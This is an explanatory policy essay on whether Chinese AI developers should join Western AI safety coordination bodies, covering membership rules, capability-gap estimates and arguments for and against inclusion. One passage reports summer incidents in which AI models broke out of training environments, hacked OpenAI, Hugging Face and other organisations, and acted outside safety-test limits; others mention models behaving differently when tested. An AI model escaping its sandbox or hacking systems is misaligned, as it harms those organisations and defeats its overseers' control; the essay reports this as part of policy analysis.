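# What AI safety coordination loses and gains by excluding Chinese developers

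## AI safety coordination and the place of Chinese developers in it

AI safety coordination is the work that AI companies and governments do, together or in parallel, to reduce the dangers of advanced AI. They are chiefly concerned with severe dangers, namely help with making biological or chemical weapons, automated cyberattacks, and AI systems that escape their developers' control. Most of this work takes place in bodies that American companies and a group of mostly allied governments set up, and few of those bodies have a Chinese member. Yet the closest competitors of the leading American models come from China, and Chinese companies publish many of their models for anyone to download. Even people who agree about the dangers have different views on whether the absence of Chinese members makes them worse.

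A Chinese developer is a company based in China that trains advanced general-purpose AI models, such as Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI or Zhipu AI. A Western-only coalition is a group of US and allied developers, governments or both that coordinates on AI safety without Chinese members. "Western" is used loosely, since one of the main groups includes Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. Coordination in the strict sense means pursuing agreed goals separately, as when two companies each run the same test on their own models. Collaboration means working jointly, as when they build the test together. Cooperation covers both.

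### What coordination consists of

Much of AI safety coordination consists of sharing information. Developers can warn one another about new ways to get around a model's safeguards, or about criminal groups that have started using their products. They can also report AI incidents, in which an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm, or escapes its developer's control.

Developers and governments also try to agree on tests and safety frameworks. A safety framework is a developer's published statement of which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. For example, a company might promise to withhold any model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen. Shared tests let outsiders compare companies' promises.

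Coordination also extends to joint research. Since April 2024, the US National Nuclear Security Administration and the national laboratories have tested, in a top-secret setting, whether Anthropic's models could help nuclear proliferation. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the agency and Anthropic then built classifiers, programs that sort dangerous nuclear requests from harmless ones, and other developers are now getting the method through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The Forum lists no Chinese developer among its members.

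The most demanding kind of coordination is reciprocal restraint, in which developers slow or limit AI development on condition that their rivals do the same. It depends on verification, which means checking, without relying on a party's word, that it is keeping the agreement. Verification is necessary because a developer that slows down while its rival secretly does not will lose ground.

Any of these activities can help a competitor as well as protect the public. Capability leakage occurs when a rival gains knowledge that helps it build stronger models, whether through theft, copying or shared safety work. For example, a full account of how a model learned to deceive its testers may reveal a lot about how its developer trained it.

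### The main bodies and their members

The Frontier Model Forum is the companies' own non-profit, founded in 2023. Its members fund it and sit on its board. The Forum's *Our mission* lists three tasks: to identify best practices and support standards, to advance the science of AI safety and security, and to help industry, government, academia and civil society share information. The Forum focuses on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and on advanced cyber threats, and it does not lobby. Its members now also share information on distillation, which is the training of a model on the outputs of a stronger one, with or without the owner's permission.

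The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It lists no Chinese developers, but it also omits xAI, the American company behind the Grok models, so nationality cannot fully explain who is a member. The membership criteria contain nothing about nationality. An applicant must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. It must publicly acknowledge that such models pose risks, publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing them, and have safety reviews that can lead it to delay or suspend a model. It must also support outside research and evaluation, and commit to participating and contributing funds for at least three years.

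The Frontier Model Forum's membership criteria include a technical threshold, which has changed since the Forum was founded. In the founding announcement, as Longterm Wiki reproduces it, a frontier model had to exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models. The Forum now counts any general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months, a definition it made broad so that more companies could contribute. A developer some months behind the leaders therefore qualifies on capability.

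Governments have a parallel body, an international network of AI safety institutes, which are public offices that study and test advanced models. Ten members formed it in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The mission statement, the Government of Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, lists research and testing among four priorities. In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made Britain its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a new focus on the science of measurement.

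The American office in the network is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. It has voluntary arrangements to evaluate models from the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI. An executive order of June 2026 added a classified test of cyber capabilities. Asia Society notes that developers may give the government up to 30 days' access before release for this test.

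The same testers can also examine Chinese models. In July 2026, CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), examined Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 within a week of its launch, although Moonshot was not a member. According to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), they could run only a selection of their cyber tests because of how Moonshot was hosting the model. This suggests that exclusion makes testing slower and less complete but does not cut off access entirely.

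Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to a report in The Information cited in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). It would be modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves, and would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. The three companies hope to open it by early 2027, but its enforcement powers are still unknown.

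In other forums, the division between members and outsiders is much less clear. The AI summits, a series of meetings of governments and companies that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, have included Chinese participants from the start. China, the United States and the European Union all signed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised the potential for serious harm from frontier AI. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI signed the company commitments made at Seoul in 2024. China also signed the closing statement at Paris in 2025, which the United States and Britain declined to sign.

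The two governments also talk directly, though intermittently. They held a first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society calls this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries so far. The Geneva dialogue did not continue after the change of administration in Washington. Beijing announced a new dialogue as an outcome of the May 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, while Washington at first issued no statement of its own.

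Chinese and American organizations are least separated in technical standards and research. The Agentic AI Foundation, whose founders include Anthropic and OpenAI, develops open standards for AI agents. In October 2026 it announced that the Chinese payments company Ant Group had joined as a Gold Member (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). The foundation had 305 members in total. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore belong to a body with a Chinese member that works on the security and governance of agents, among other subjects, although the Frontier Model Forum, to which they also belong, has no Chinese members. Researchers at Chinese and American institutions also still write together. The Singapore Consensus, a 2025 statement of research priorities for AI safety, had contributors from Chinese universities and American AI companies.

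### Chinese developers and their distance from the frontier

In the United States, the main competitors at the frontier are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. China has dozens of companies that make competitive models, according to *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026). DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund. Zhipu AI, which now trades as Z.ai and makes the GLM models, came out of Tsinghua University. Moonshot AI makes Kimi, and the e-commerce group Alibaba makes Qwen. ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei also have their own model families. Newcomers arrive quickly. The food-delivery company Meituan entered in June 2026 with LongCat 2.0, which it trained without Nvidia chips, and by the end of the month the model was among the three most used on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models.

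This spread affects how much an agreement can cover. Three companies can settle many issues among themselves, and an agreement among them covers most frontier AI development in the United States. An agreement that added DeepSeek and Moonshot would still leave out most of the Chinese companies that could take their place.

Many of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify their trained parameters. Someone who further trains or alters another developer's open-weight model creates a derivative model. The original developer cannot recall the weights once they are public, and users can remove its safeguards.

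How far these models trail is disputed. The usual measure is the capability lead, which is the number of months a trailing developer needs to match what the leading one can do today. The US government's estimate comes from CAISI (2026), which tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI borrowed its method from the scoring of school examinations. Each model i has an ability θᵢ, each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Fitting this formula to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks puts every model on one scale, and plotting the scores by release date shows how long ago an American model matched the Chinese model's current score. DeepSeek V4 scored 800, close to GPT-5, which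 had come out about eight months earlier. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 200 points triple the odds of solving a given task, so GPT-5.5's odds were roughly twelve times those of DeepSeek V4.

DeepSeek's own figures suggested a gap of only two months. The two estimates differ mainly because they rely on different tests. On a well-known set of graduate-level science questions, V4 got 90% and GPT-5.5 got 96%. On an unpublished software test that CAISI built, V4 got 44% and GPT-5.5 got 78%. CAISI fixed its list of tests before seeing any results, which is a good reason to prefer its estimate to DeepSeek's.

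Eight months is also close to the longer-term average. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. Other estimates from 2026 are shorter. In a later study reported by NDTV, the British government's AI Security Institute put leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Epoch AI also found an average lag of four months since January 2026, but it compared open-weight models from any country with closed ones.

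After Kimi K3 came out in July, the eight-month American lead may have collapsed, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The newsletter Interconnects suggested a gap of three to five months. In a joint test, however, UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 was still behind the best American models at hacking. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got to step 17 on average, while the best American models got to between 28 and 29. On 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in Chrome's software, its safeguards did not stop it from trying, but it never gained full control of the target, which the best models did about 20 times.

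Reports from the last few weeks differ on how far Chinese models trail American ones. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says the gap may be as long as nine months and cites export controls and a crackdown on distillation. Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, took 93 days to match one proprietary American model but still trails the best closed ones, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). The American lead at the end of 2026 is probably between three and nine months, and probably wider in cyber operations than on public benchmarks. These figures compare released models. If American companies hold back stronger models for longer than Chinese companies do, the real lead is larger.

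### Why Chinese developers are absent

Even the longest of these recent estimates is under a year, so the best Chinese models would meet the Frontier Model Forum's technical threshold. Their developers must be absent for some other reason, and there are four possibilities.

Rules that bar Chinese firms seem to be rarer than you would expect from the membership lists, and the Forum's published criteria contain none. Outright bars are easier to find on products. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict access to their services in China.

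US law can also deter contact without forbidding membership. Zhipu AI has been on the Commerce Department's Entity List since January 2025, so exports of US technology to it need a licence. A listed company may attend a meeting, but an American who gives it unpublished technical information may be making an export. The restrictions can also change abruptly. In 2026 the department used its export powers to bar all foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Asia Society writes that it acted out of concern that foreign adversaries could get round the model's safeguards. Such changes give company lawyers reason to advise against a shared working group.

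Sometimes Chinese developers are absent because nobody invited them. The institutes' network grew out of an agreement among the heads of particular offices, and the three American companies planning the Standards Authority are free to choose whom they approach. Organizers may be wary of state-linked firms, meaning companies that a government owns in part, directs, or can compel to serve its military or intelligence services, but they don't have to give a reason for not inviting someone.

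The remaining cause is that the Chinese firms or Beijing choose to stay out. A developer may not want to publish its safety guidelines, pay the Forum's fees or let outsiders examine its reviews. Beijing may prefer bodies in which it has more influence, or may have nobody suitable to send because, according to Asia Society, China still lacks a body with clear authority to evaluate frontier AI risks.

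Exclusion is responsible for the harm from a Chinese developer's absence only under the first three causes. If the developer would have stayed away anyway, letting it join would not prevent that harm. The causes are hard to tell apart in practice because the Forum publishes its members and criteria but not its applicants, so an outsider cannot distinguish a refusal from a lack of interest. A company that expects a refusal also has little reason to apply. A useful assessment would therefore compare what Chinese developers do now with what they would do as members, allowing for the chance that they would decline to join.

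### Three positions

ABC News reports that two leading American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, call protecting the American lead in AI a matter of national security but also call for cooperation with China on safety. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing AI development, with both continued limits on chip sales to China and China's cooperation. The Chinese foreign ministry answered that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI. Yet Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, said the same week that the two countries should build up their dialogue on the subject.

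Opponents of including Chinese developers argue that membership would leak capabilities, shorten a lead that gives time for safety work, and lend respectability to state-linked firms. Supporters argue that rules and warnings protect nobody for long if they don't reach the makers of widely used models, and that no developer will accept lasting restraint while its rivals stay outside. A third group would decide subject by subject, including Chinese developers only where the common danger is large and the knowledge exchanged gives little away.

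## The case for keeping Chinese developers out

Members of Congress, former officials and analysts at Washington think tanks make this case, as does Anthropic's chief executive, with reservations. Few of them write about who should belong to safety bodies. They usually discuss chip sales or talks between governments, so the argument about safety bodies has to be inferred from those discussions. It consists of five claims: the Chinese government can obtain whatever a Chinese firm learns; much safety knowledge also helps in building stronger models; a lead held by democracies gives them time for safety work; a small group of similar firms agrees faster and on more; and membership is more valuable if offered later as a reward than if granted now.

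### Exclusion is a separate measure from export controls

Export controls deny Chinese developers hardware. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD 2026) told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that licensing Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China would speed up Chinese military modernisation and help subsidised Chinese companies compete with American ones. Fedasiuk (2026) argues in *AI Exports and the Dream of a "Tech West"* that America should sell computing power to the world, but not to China. Neither these arguments nor limits on who may use a model depend on who sits in a working group on safety tests. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, described a September 2025 rule that bars companies anywhere in the world from using Anthropic's models if they are majority-owned by Chinese entities.

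Many people who support export controls on chips also support talks with China. Chris McGuire led US-China AI policy at the National Security Council under President Biden. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before the May 2026 summit, he recommends "maximum pressure" on chips and a narrow dialogue on safety. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, would hold technical talks and keep export controls off the agenda. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) rejects any deal that eases chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. The R Street Institute, in *AI Dialogue with China*, favours talks without a signed agreement, partly because AI has nothing as countable as the naval tonnage in older arms treaties.

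A government could just as coherently do the opposite, selling chips to China for the revenue while keeping Chinese engineers out of a group that shares information about unfixed weaknesses. Most claims about how far American policy has slowed Chinese AI are about chips, so they provide very little evidence about the effects of exclusion from safety work.

### What a Chinese firm learns, its government can obtain

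In June 2026, the Trump administration blocked sales of controlled chips to Chinese companies outside mainland China. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, said at the time that the Chinese Communist Party's national security laws bind Chinese companies wherever they operate (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar*, 2026). He was talking about chips, but the same reasoning applies to safety coordination. If Alibaba's engineers join a working group, other members should assume that the Chinese state can read the engineers' notes, since Chinese law obliges organisations to assist with state intelligence work.

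Legal power alone doesn't settle the matter, though. The state would also have to want what the firm had learned, and the firm would have to have learned it from the coalition rather than from a journal or a stolen file. The text of the law is evidence of the power, but evidence of its use would come from cases where an agency demanded material that a firm had received in confidence, and outsiders rarely see those. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, reports that the Chinese military already buys commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. These purchases don't show that the military would also get confidential safety material, although a firm with military customers has less reason to refuse a request for it.

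Force Distance Times' *Cooperate or Compete?* (2024), by Emily de la Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic, is the most direct attack on AI safety cooperation with Beijing. It recounts the closest precedent for a joint project, which comes from nuclear power. A 2006 agreement put the AP1000, a reactor designed by the American company Westinghouse, at the core of China's nuclear programme. While Westinghouse worked with China over the next decade, entities tied to the Chinese government stole the company's technical and design data, and by 2020 China had a state-owned competitor.

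The Westinghouse case is a serious warning, but the company was supplying reactors, so valuable designs were part of the business. A safety body could choose not to share such designs. People can also steal information without belonging to the body. Moolenaar told a hearing in April 2026, as Quaggin reported, that China will buy what it can and steal what it can't. If he is right, exclusion closes one of several routes and protects only what China could not have obtained through the others.

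### Safety knowledge that helps build stronger models

The claim that safety research would give Chinese developers useful technology has the least direct support. McGuire comes closest when he writes that Beijing treats safety dialogues as a way to get the technology it needs to catch up. His evidence is the 2024 Geneva meeting, to which Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. Those complaints show that Beijing wanted chips, but not that safety research contains anything a rival could build with. A government trying to collect technical secrets would probably have sent technical experts.

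There are still good reasons to take the claim seriously. Safety researchers helped develop training from human feedback, now a standard step in making chatbots useful. Sharing private tests could also ruin them as measures. CAISI's unpublished software test exposed a gap that the public benchmarks had mostly hidden, but DeepSeek could train its models on the test if it had a copy.

Anthropic's account of computing power gives another reason to exclude Chinese developers. Better algorithms multiply what a developer can do with its chips, but finding them takes many experiments, which also use chips. A developer short of chips therefore has the most to gain from other developers' results. Anthropic cites an analysis that puts Huawei's output, measured in total processing performance, at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

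Other safety knowledge seems useless for training. A warning that a criminal group has opened fake accounts does not make a model more capable, and neither does a list of questions about pathogens that a model should refuse to answer. So the claim is probably true of some safety knowledge and false of the rest. To show that it holds generally, someone would have to trace particular safety findings into rivals' models and show that the models improved, which McGuire and Moolenaar do not attempt.

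### A lead as time to spend on safety

The best-known version of this claim comes from Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. He rules out a general halt, arguing that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going and nobody could make them stop. But he thinks the democracies could slow them by denying them chips and the machines that make chips. This would create a "buffer" that let the democracies build powerful AI more carefully and still finish comfortably ahead. He expects the buffer to last at most a few years, because China will eventually make its own chips.

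Amodei told ChinaTalk that if the two countries are neck and neck at every stage, it is rational for each to keep pushing, and almost nothing will restrain either. Anthropic's paper argues that companies in such a race would release models sooner and test them less, and that governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It calls for a US lead of 12 to 24 months. McGuire thinks tighter chip controls could extend the lead from eight months to 18 or 24.

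People who hold this view worry about small losses because, when the lead is short, they can use up all the time available for extra care. Suppose the democracies insist on finishing at least six months ahead (a figure chosen only for illustration) and can use the rest of their lead for extra care. An eight-month lead would give them two months for it, and an 18-month lead would give them 12. A leak that shortened the lead by two months would use up all of that time in the first case but only a sixth of it in the second.

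Leading developers have used their lead time for safety at least once. In April 2026 Anthropic released its Mythos Preview model, which is unusually good at finding software flaws, only to selected partners. According to Anthropic, Mozilla then fixed more Firefox security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Defenders got a head start because no hostile developer had an equivalent model yet.

Amodei also gives the best reason to doubt that a longer lead over China would bring restraint. He writes that AI is worth trillions of dollars a year, which makes any restraint very hard to impose. An American company's nearest rival is usually another American company, and a lead over China does nothing to slow the race between them. He would rely on a common legal framework to restrain them, but he says in the same essay that American policymakers had largely rejected even the modest rules he wanted.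 Without such a framework, companies could use the lead to race one another.

The argument also leaves "lead" undefined. In *The Race to What?*, a critique of Amodei's later writing, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities the lead is in, how large it is, how long it would last, and how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage. China might skip safety tests to catch up, which would cancel some of the benefit of the lead.

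Amodei's buffer comes from chip controls. Excluding Chinese developers adds to it only if cooperating with them on safety would have shortened the American lead appreciably. Mahmood (2026), urging Congress to act against China's acquisition of American AI, cited Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models lag American ones by an average of seven months. Chinese developers were outside the Frontier Model Forum for most of the years that figure covers, and the lead has not clearly widened since. Exclusion was plainly not enough to produce a long lead. These figures don't show whether the gap would have been smaller with Chinese members.

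### Agreement among a few similar firms

Companies that answer to the same courts can make their promises legally binding. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes compulsory outside testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that would speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed, and companies would have to report serious incidents promptly. An American regulator could enforce these rules against OpenAI. It could bar DeepSeek from the American market, but it could not inspect DeepSeek's offices in Hangzhou.

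Distillation is probably the clearest example of a subject that American companies need to discuss without Chinese developers. Anthropic accuses Chinese developers of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to copy American models, and it wants American companies to share more technical information on how to detect this copying. If the suspected companies took part, they could learn how to avoid detection.

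Differences in safety practice would also slow coordination. Anthropic reports that, as of 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results, and none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. A standard that all of them could accept at once might be weak.

Testing the claim would mean comparing what groups with and without Chinese members have agreed, how quickly, and how binding the agreements are. The Bletchley Declaration, which China signed, imposed no duties, while the Forum's members exchange information they can act on. That fits the claim, but the comparison is loose because governments writing a declaration and companies sharing warnings have such different jobs. The claim is also much stronger for a few American companies than for the wider coalition, which doesn't share one legal system. The members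 of the government network each have their own laws, and they split over the Paris statement.

### Membership as a reward for good conduct

De la Bruyère and Picarsic write that "cooperation should be earned, not assumed." They point to UN sanctions on North Korea, which China voted for. In 2022 the G7, the EU and three other countries asked China to stop helping banned petroleum products reach North Korea, without success. De la Bruyère and Picarsic expect the same with AI. They think Beijing would offer nominal cooperation in exchange for technology, sign agreements that hold American companies back, break those agreements, and then ask for more concessions in return for keeping them. Moolenaar made a similar complaint about a trade deal. He told a summit held by Kharon, a risk-analysis company, that China often fails to keep its commitments.

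Amodei's more welcoming coalition would begin with like-minded democracies and then admit other countries willing to meet its standards. Members would share chips, trade and defence, and he hopes the whole world would eventually join. Washington has already put blunter pressure on countries to side with it. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US is about to make its allies pick a side*, reports a leaked State Department letter warning 35 partner nations that they could not belong to both American and Chinese AI initiatives.

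McGuire argues for waiting because he thinks Beijing will bargain seriously only once it fears falling far behind. His historical example doesn't quite support this. By his account, nuclear talks with Moscow achieved nothing until the Cuban Missile Crisis, and the hotline and test-ban agreements came nine months after it. This suggests that fear shared by both sides leads to agreements, and he gives no case in which a widening gap alone led to one.

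A reward also has to be worth having. Amodei's coalition offers chips and markets, whereas a seat at the Frontier Model Forum brings fees and obligations but no chips. The candidate also has to believe the offer is real. *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a reader's letter in The Straits Times, argues that Amodei's language about China leaves little room for engagement, even though his September essay on slowing AI asked for Chinese cooperation.

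Offering a place as a reward for good conduct is also hard to reconcile with excluding developers out of fear of the Chinese state. A Chinese developer could publish its tests and keep every promise for years, and Chinese law would still apply to it. If that law is a sufficient reason to keep the developer out, good conduct can never earn it a place. Defenders of exclusion could answer that Beijing has to change its conduct, but a company cannot bring that about. Or they could admit well-behaved companies to less sensitive work, but that would give up complete exclusion.

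### What is left to protect when research is public

Even if all five claims are true, excluding Chinese developers from coordination does not stop them from reading published safety research. American companies publish a great deal of it, and Chinese and American researchers write some of it together.

Supporters of exclusion reply that it would withhold only unpublished material, such as a way around a safeguard that the developer hasn't fixed yet, the design of a private test, or the way a company guards its model weights. Amodei makes a similar distinction in the notes to *The Adolescence of Technology*. He suggests that companies might share advances that make their safety classifiers cheaper to run, but he would not require them to reveal which steps in making a biological weapon those classifiers block.

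The reply is sound, but it narrows the case for exclusion. The Forum's members are commercial rivals, and Google has little reason to give OpenAI, let alone a whole group, a finding that would help it build a stronger model. Members therefore already screen what they share fairly strictly. Much of the sensitive information that remains is dangerous because it could help attackers. A state with a large hacking force, for example, would want a working way around a safeguard before it was fixed. The case for exclusion is strongest for live vulnerabilities and security arrangements, and weakest for testing standards and incident categories, which the members mean to publish anyway.

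## The case for bringing Chinese developers in

Scientists in China and the West, former American officials and the Chinese government all argue for more cooperation with China on AI safety. Like the advocates of exclusion, they rarely discuss who should sit in a developers' working group, and most have in mind talks between governments or scientists. Applied to developers, their reasoning goes roughly like this. A serious AI accident or attack would not stop at a border, so everyone depends on every capable developer, including those in China, to be careful. Developers become more careful when they share tests and answer to their peers. If the coalition excludes Chinese developers, they will build rival institutions, and the coalition will know less about their work.

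### Who makes the case, and what they want

The scientists' version of the case comes mainly from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings that Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin began in October 2023. Yao and Zhang are at Tsinghua University in Beijing, whose *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists five meetings, each with a joint statement. In Beijing in March 2024, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, the participants proposed a ban on developing AI systems that can copy or improve themselves without human help, seek power, deceive their creators, or enable cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. In Venice six months later, they called AI safety a "global public good". Under their enforcement plan, described in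 Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, developers would have to show their own governments that their systems will not do any of these things, and countries could make access to their markets depend on compliance.

Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, takes a similar view. Its founder, Brian Tse, signed the 2025 IDAIS statement, and one of its staff was a lead writer of the second Singapore Consensus. That document, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann et al., 2026), argues that sharing much of what safety research finds, apart from sensitive intellectual property, often benefits every party with little or no loss of competitive advantage.

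Former American officials argued in July 2026 that talks with China help American security even if they lead to nothing more (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, called dialogue a matter of "self-preservation" because it shows Washington where Chinese AI is going and where it is failing. Her argument would hold even if no Chinese developer became any safer.

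The Chinese government wants an equal say in the rules for AI. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, it released a Global AI Governance Action Plan and proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. Concordia AI's newsletter, in a *Special Edition* on the conference, found detailed safety proposals in the plan but could not tell how China would carry them out. The organisation now exists, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026), which gives the organisation's aim as developing AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". President Xi said that AI should not be a "solo performance" by one country, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

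For Beijing, fairness includes access to technology. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests when he visited Washington in September. Pakistan, a founding member of the new organisation, told the UN Security Council the same week that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology".

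Some Chinese scholars hold views closer to those of the scientists. In China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026), Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University separates competition over chips and models from the dangers both countries face, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks and AI agents that escape control. He suggests that the two governments name the departments responsible and agree on which incidents each must report to the other.

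A seat for Alibaba in an American-led testing group would therefore give the scientists part of what they want and Chu another source of information. But Beijing would gain little unless the seat came with real influence over the rules, and no working group on safety tests can offer Beijing chips.

### Shared dangers and the least careful developer

At their London meeting in April 2026, the IDAIS scientists warned that, on current trends, groups with very little technical skill would within a year have some of the cyberattack capabilities of states. They expect biological misuse to follow soon after. A pathogen would spread the same way whichever country's model helped make it. Casper and Mindermann add that the dangers of an open-weight model cross borders as soon as its developer releases the weights.

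Safety depends largely, though not entirely, on the least careful capable developer. Suppose developer i has a probability pᵢ of causing a catastrophe in a given period, and that the developers' chances are independent. The probability of at least one catastrophe is 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ), where ∏ is the product over all developers. With three careful developers at 1% each and a careless one at 10% (figures chosen only for illustration), the total is 12.7%. Halving the risk from all three careful developers lowers the total to 11.3%, while halving the risk from the careless one alone lowers it to 7.8%. A coalition that leaves out the careless developer can therefore address only the smaller part of the risk.

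It is much less certain that the careless developer is Chinese. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) lists the summer's accidents. In July, OpenAI models broke out of their training environment and hacked both OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Anthropic found that its models had compromised three other organisations that month. Google's Gemini and Moonshot's Kimi K3 later turned out to have acted outside the limits of safety tests too. All of these developers except Moonshot, which is Chinese, already belong to the Frontier Model Forum. The list is poor evidence about who takes the least care, because American companies may have stronger models or disclose more, but it does show that a Chinese developer can now have the same kind of accident.

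Chinese developers are also close enough to the frontier for the argument to work. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models were about 3% behind on benchmark scores after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, down from 15% early in the year. Public benchmarks probably overstate their capabilities, as they did for DeepSeek V4, but the argument doesn't require parity. If models become dangerous at a certain level of capability, a developer six months behind reaches that level six months later. Defenders can use those months to fix software flaws, which may be enough against some cyberattacks, but it is hard to see what they could do in that time to make a pathogen harmless.

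### Whether membership would change what developers do

Most of the case for inclusion assumes that membership in a Western body would improve Chinese developers' conduct. The evidence so far shows that their conduct matters, but not that membership would improve it.

Shared testing is the most concrete way that bringing Chinese developers in might improve safety. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said at a Brookings Institution event in October 2026 that technical exchanges could improve safety practice without binding either side to limits, China Daily reported. The problems he had in mind were how to measure the risk of losing control of a model, how to test a model that behaves differently when it notices the test, and how to build a sandbox (a sealed computing environment) that the model can't escape. After Kimi K3, Moonshot presumably wants better sandboxes for its own benefit.

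Peer scrutiny would influence Chinese developers through embarrassment and through the conditions of entry. To join the Frontier Model Forum on its published terms, a Chinese company would first have to issue safety guidelines and set up reviews that could delay a model. These conditions might change the company's practices more than the meetings would, but only if it wanted membership enough to meet them.

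Of the ways to engage Chinese developers, personal contact has the longest record. Zhipu AI's chief executive and ByteDance's head of research signed the Beijing statement on red lines. Zhipu's chief scientist signed the Venice statement, and a co-founder of the developer StepFun signed the Shanghai statement, each alongside a researcher from Anthropic. The scientists also presented their Beijing proposals to senior Chinese officials and company heads, and IDAIS reports that the officials were enthusiastic.

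None of this is yet evidence of changed conduct. Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments two months after its chief executive signed the Beijing statement, which fits the idea that contact leads to commitments. But a company whose chief executive already worried about AI would probably have done both anyway. The Beijing signatories cited the Cold War, when scientific and governmental coordination helped avert nuclear catastrophe. That history shows that rivals can cooperate on a common danger, but it is weaker evidence of what scientists' meetings achieve by themselves, since governments also negotiated treaties and checked compliance.

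The Singapore Consensus also gives a reason for doubt. Casper and Mindermann write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability. If they are right, developers often know what to do but don't do it. Exchanging methods would then help with the unsolved problems on Sheehan's list but do little about the rest.

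Better evidence would come from comparing how safety practices change at Chinese developers that join a body and at similar ones that don't. Suppose the share of joiners that test for biological risks rose from 20% to 60%, while the share of non-joiners rose from 20% to 40%. Half of the joiners' improvement would probably have happened anyway, perhaps because Chinese regulation had tightened. The other half might still be due to differences between companies that choose to join and those that don't. It would help if the body admitted willing applicants in stages and compared those already admitted with those still waiting.

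Decisions that put a developer at a disadvantage would be more convincing evidence of a coordination body's influence than published policies. A developer might postpone a release because another member's test had found a problem, or repair a safeguard after a private warning, while its competitors went ahead. A study of such decisions should also cover American members, because a body that has not changed Google's conduct is unlikely to change Alibaba's. Nobody seems to have published such a study for either country.

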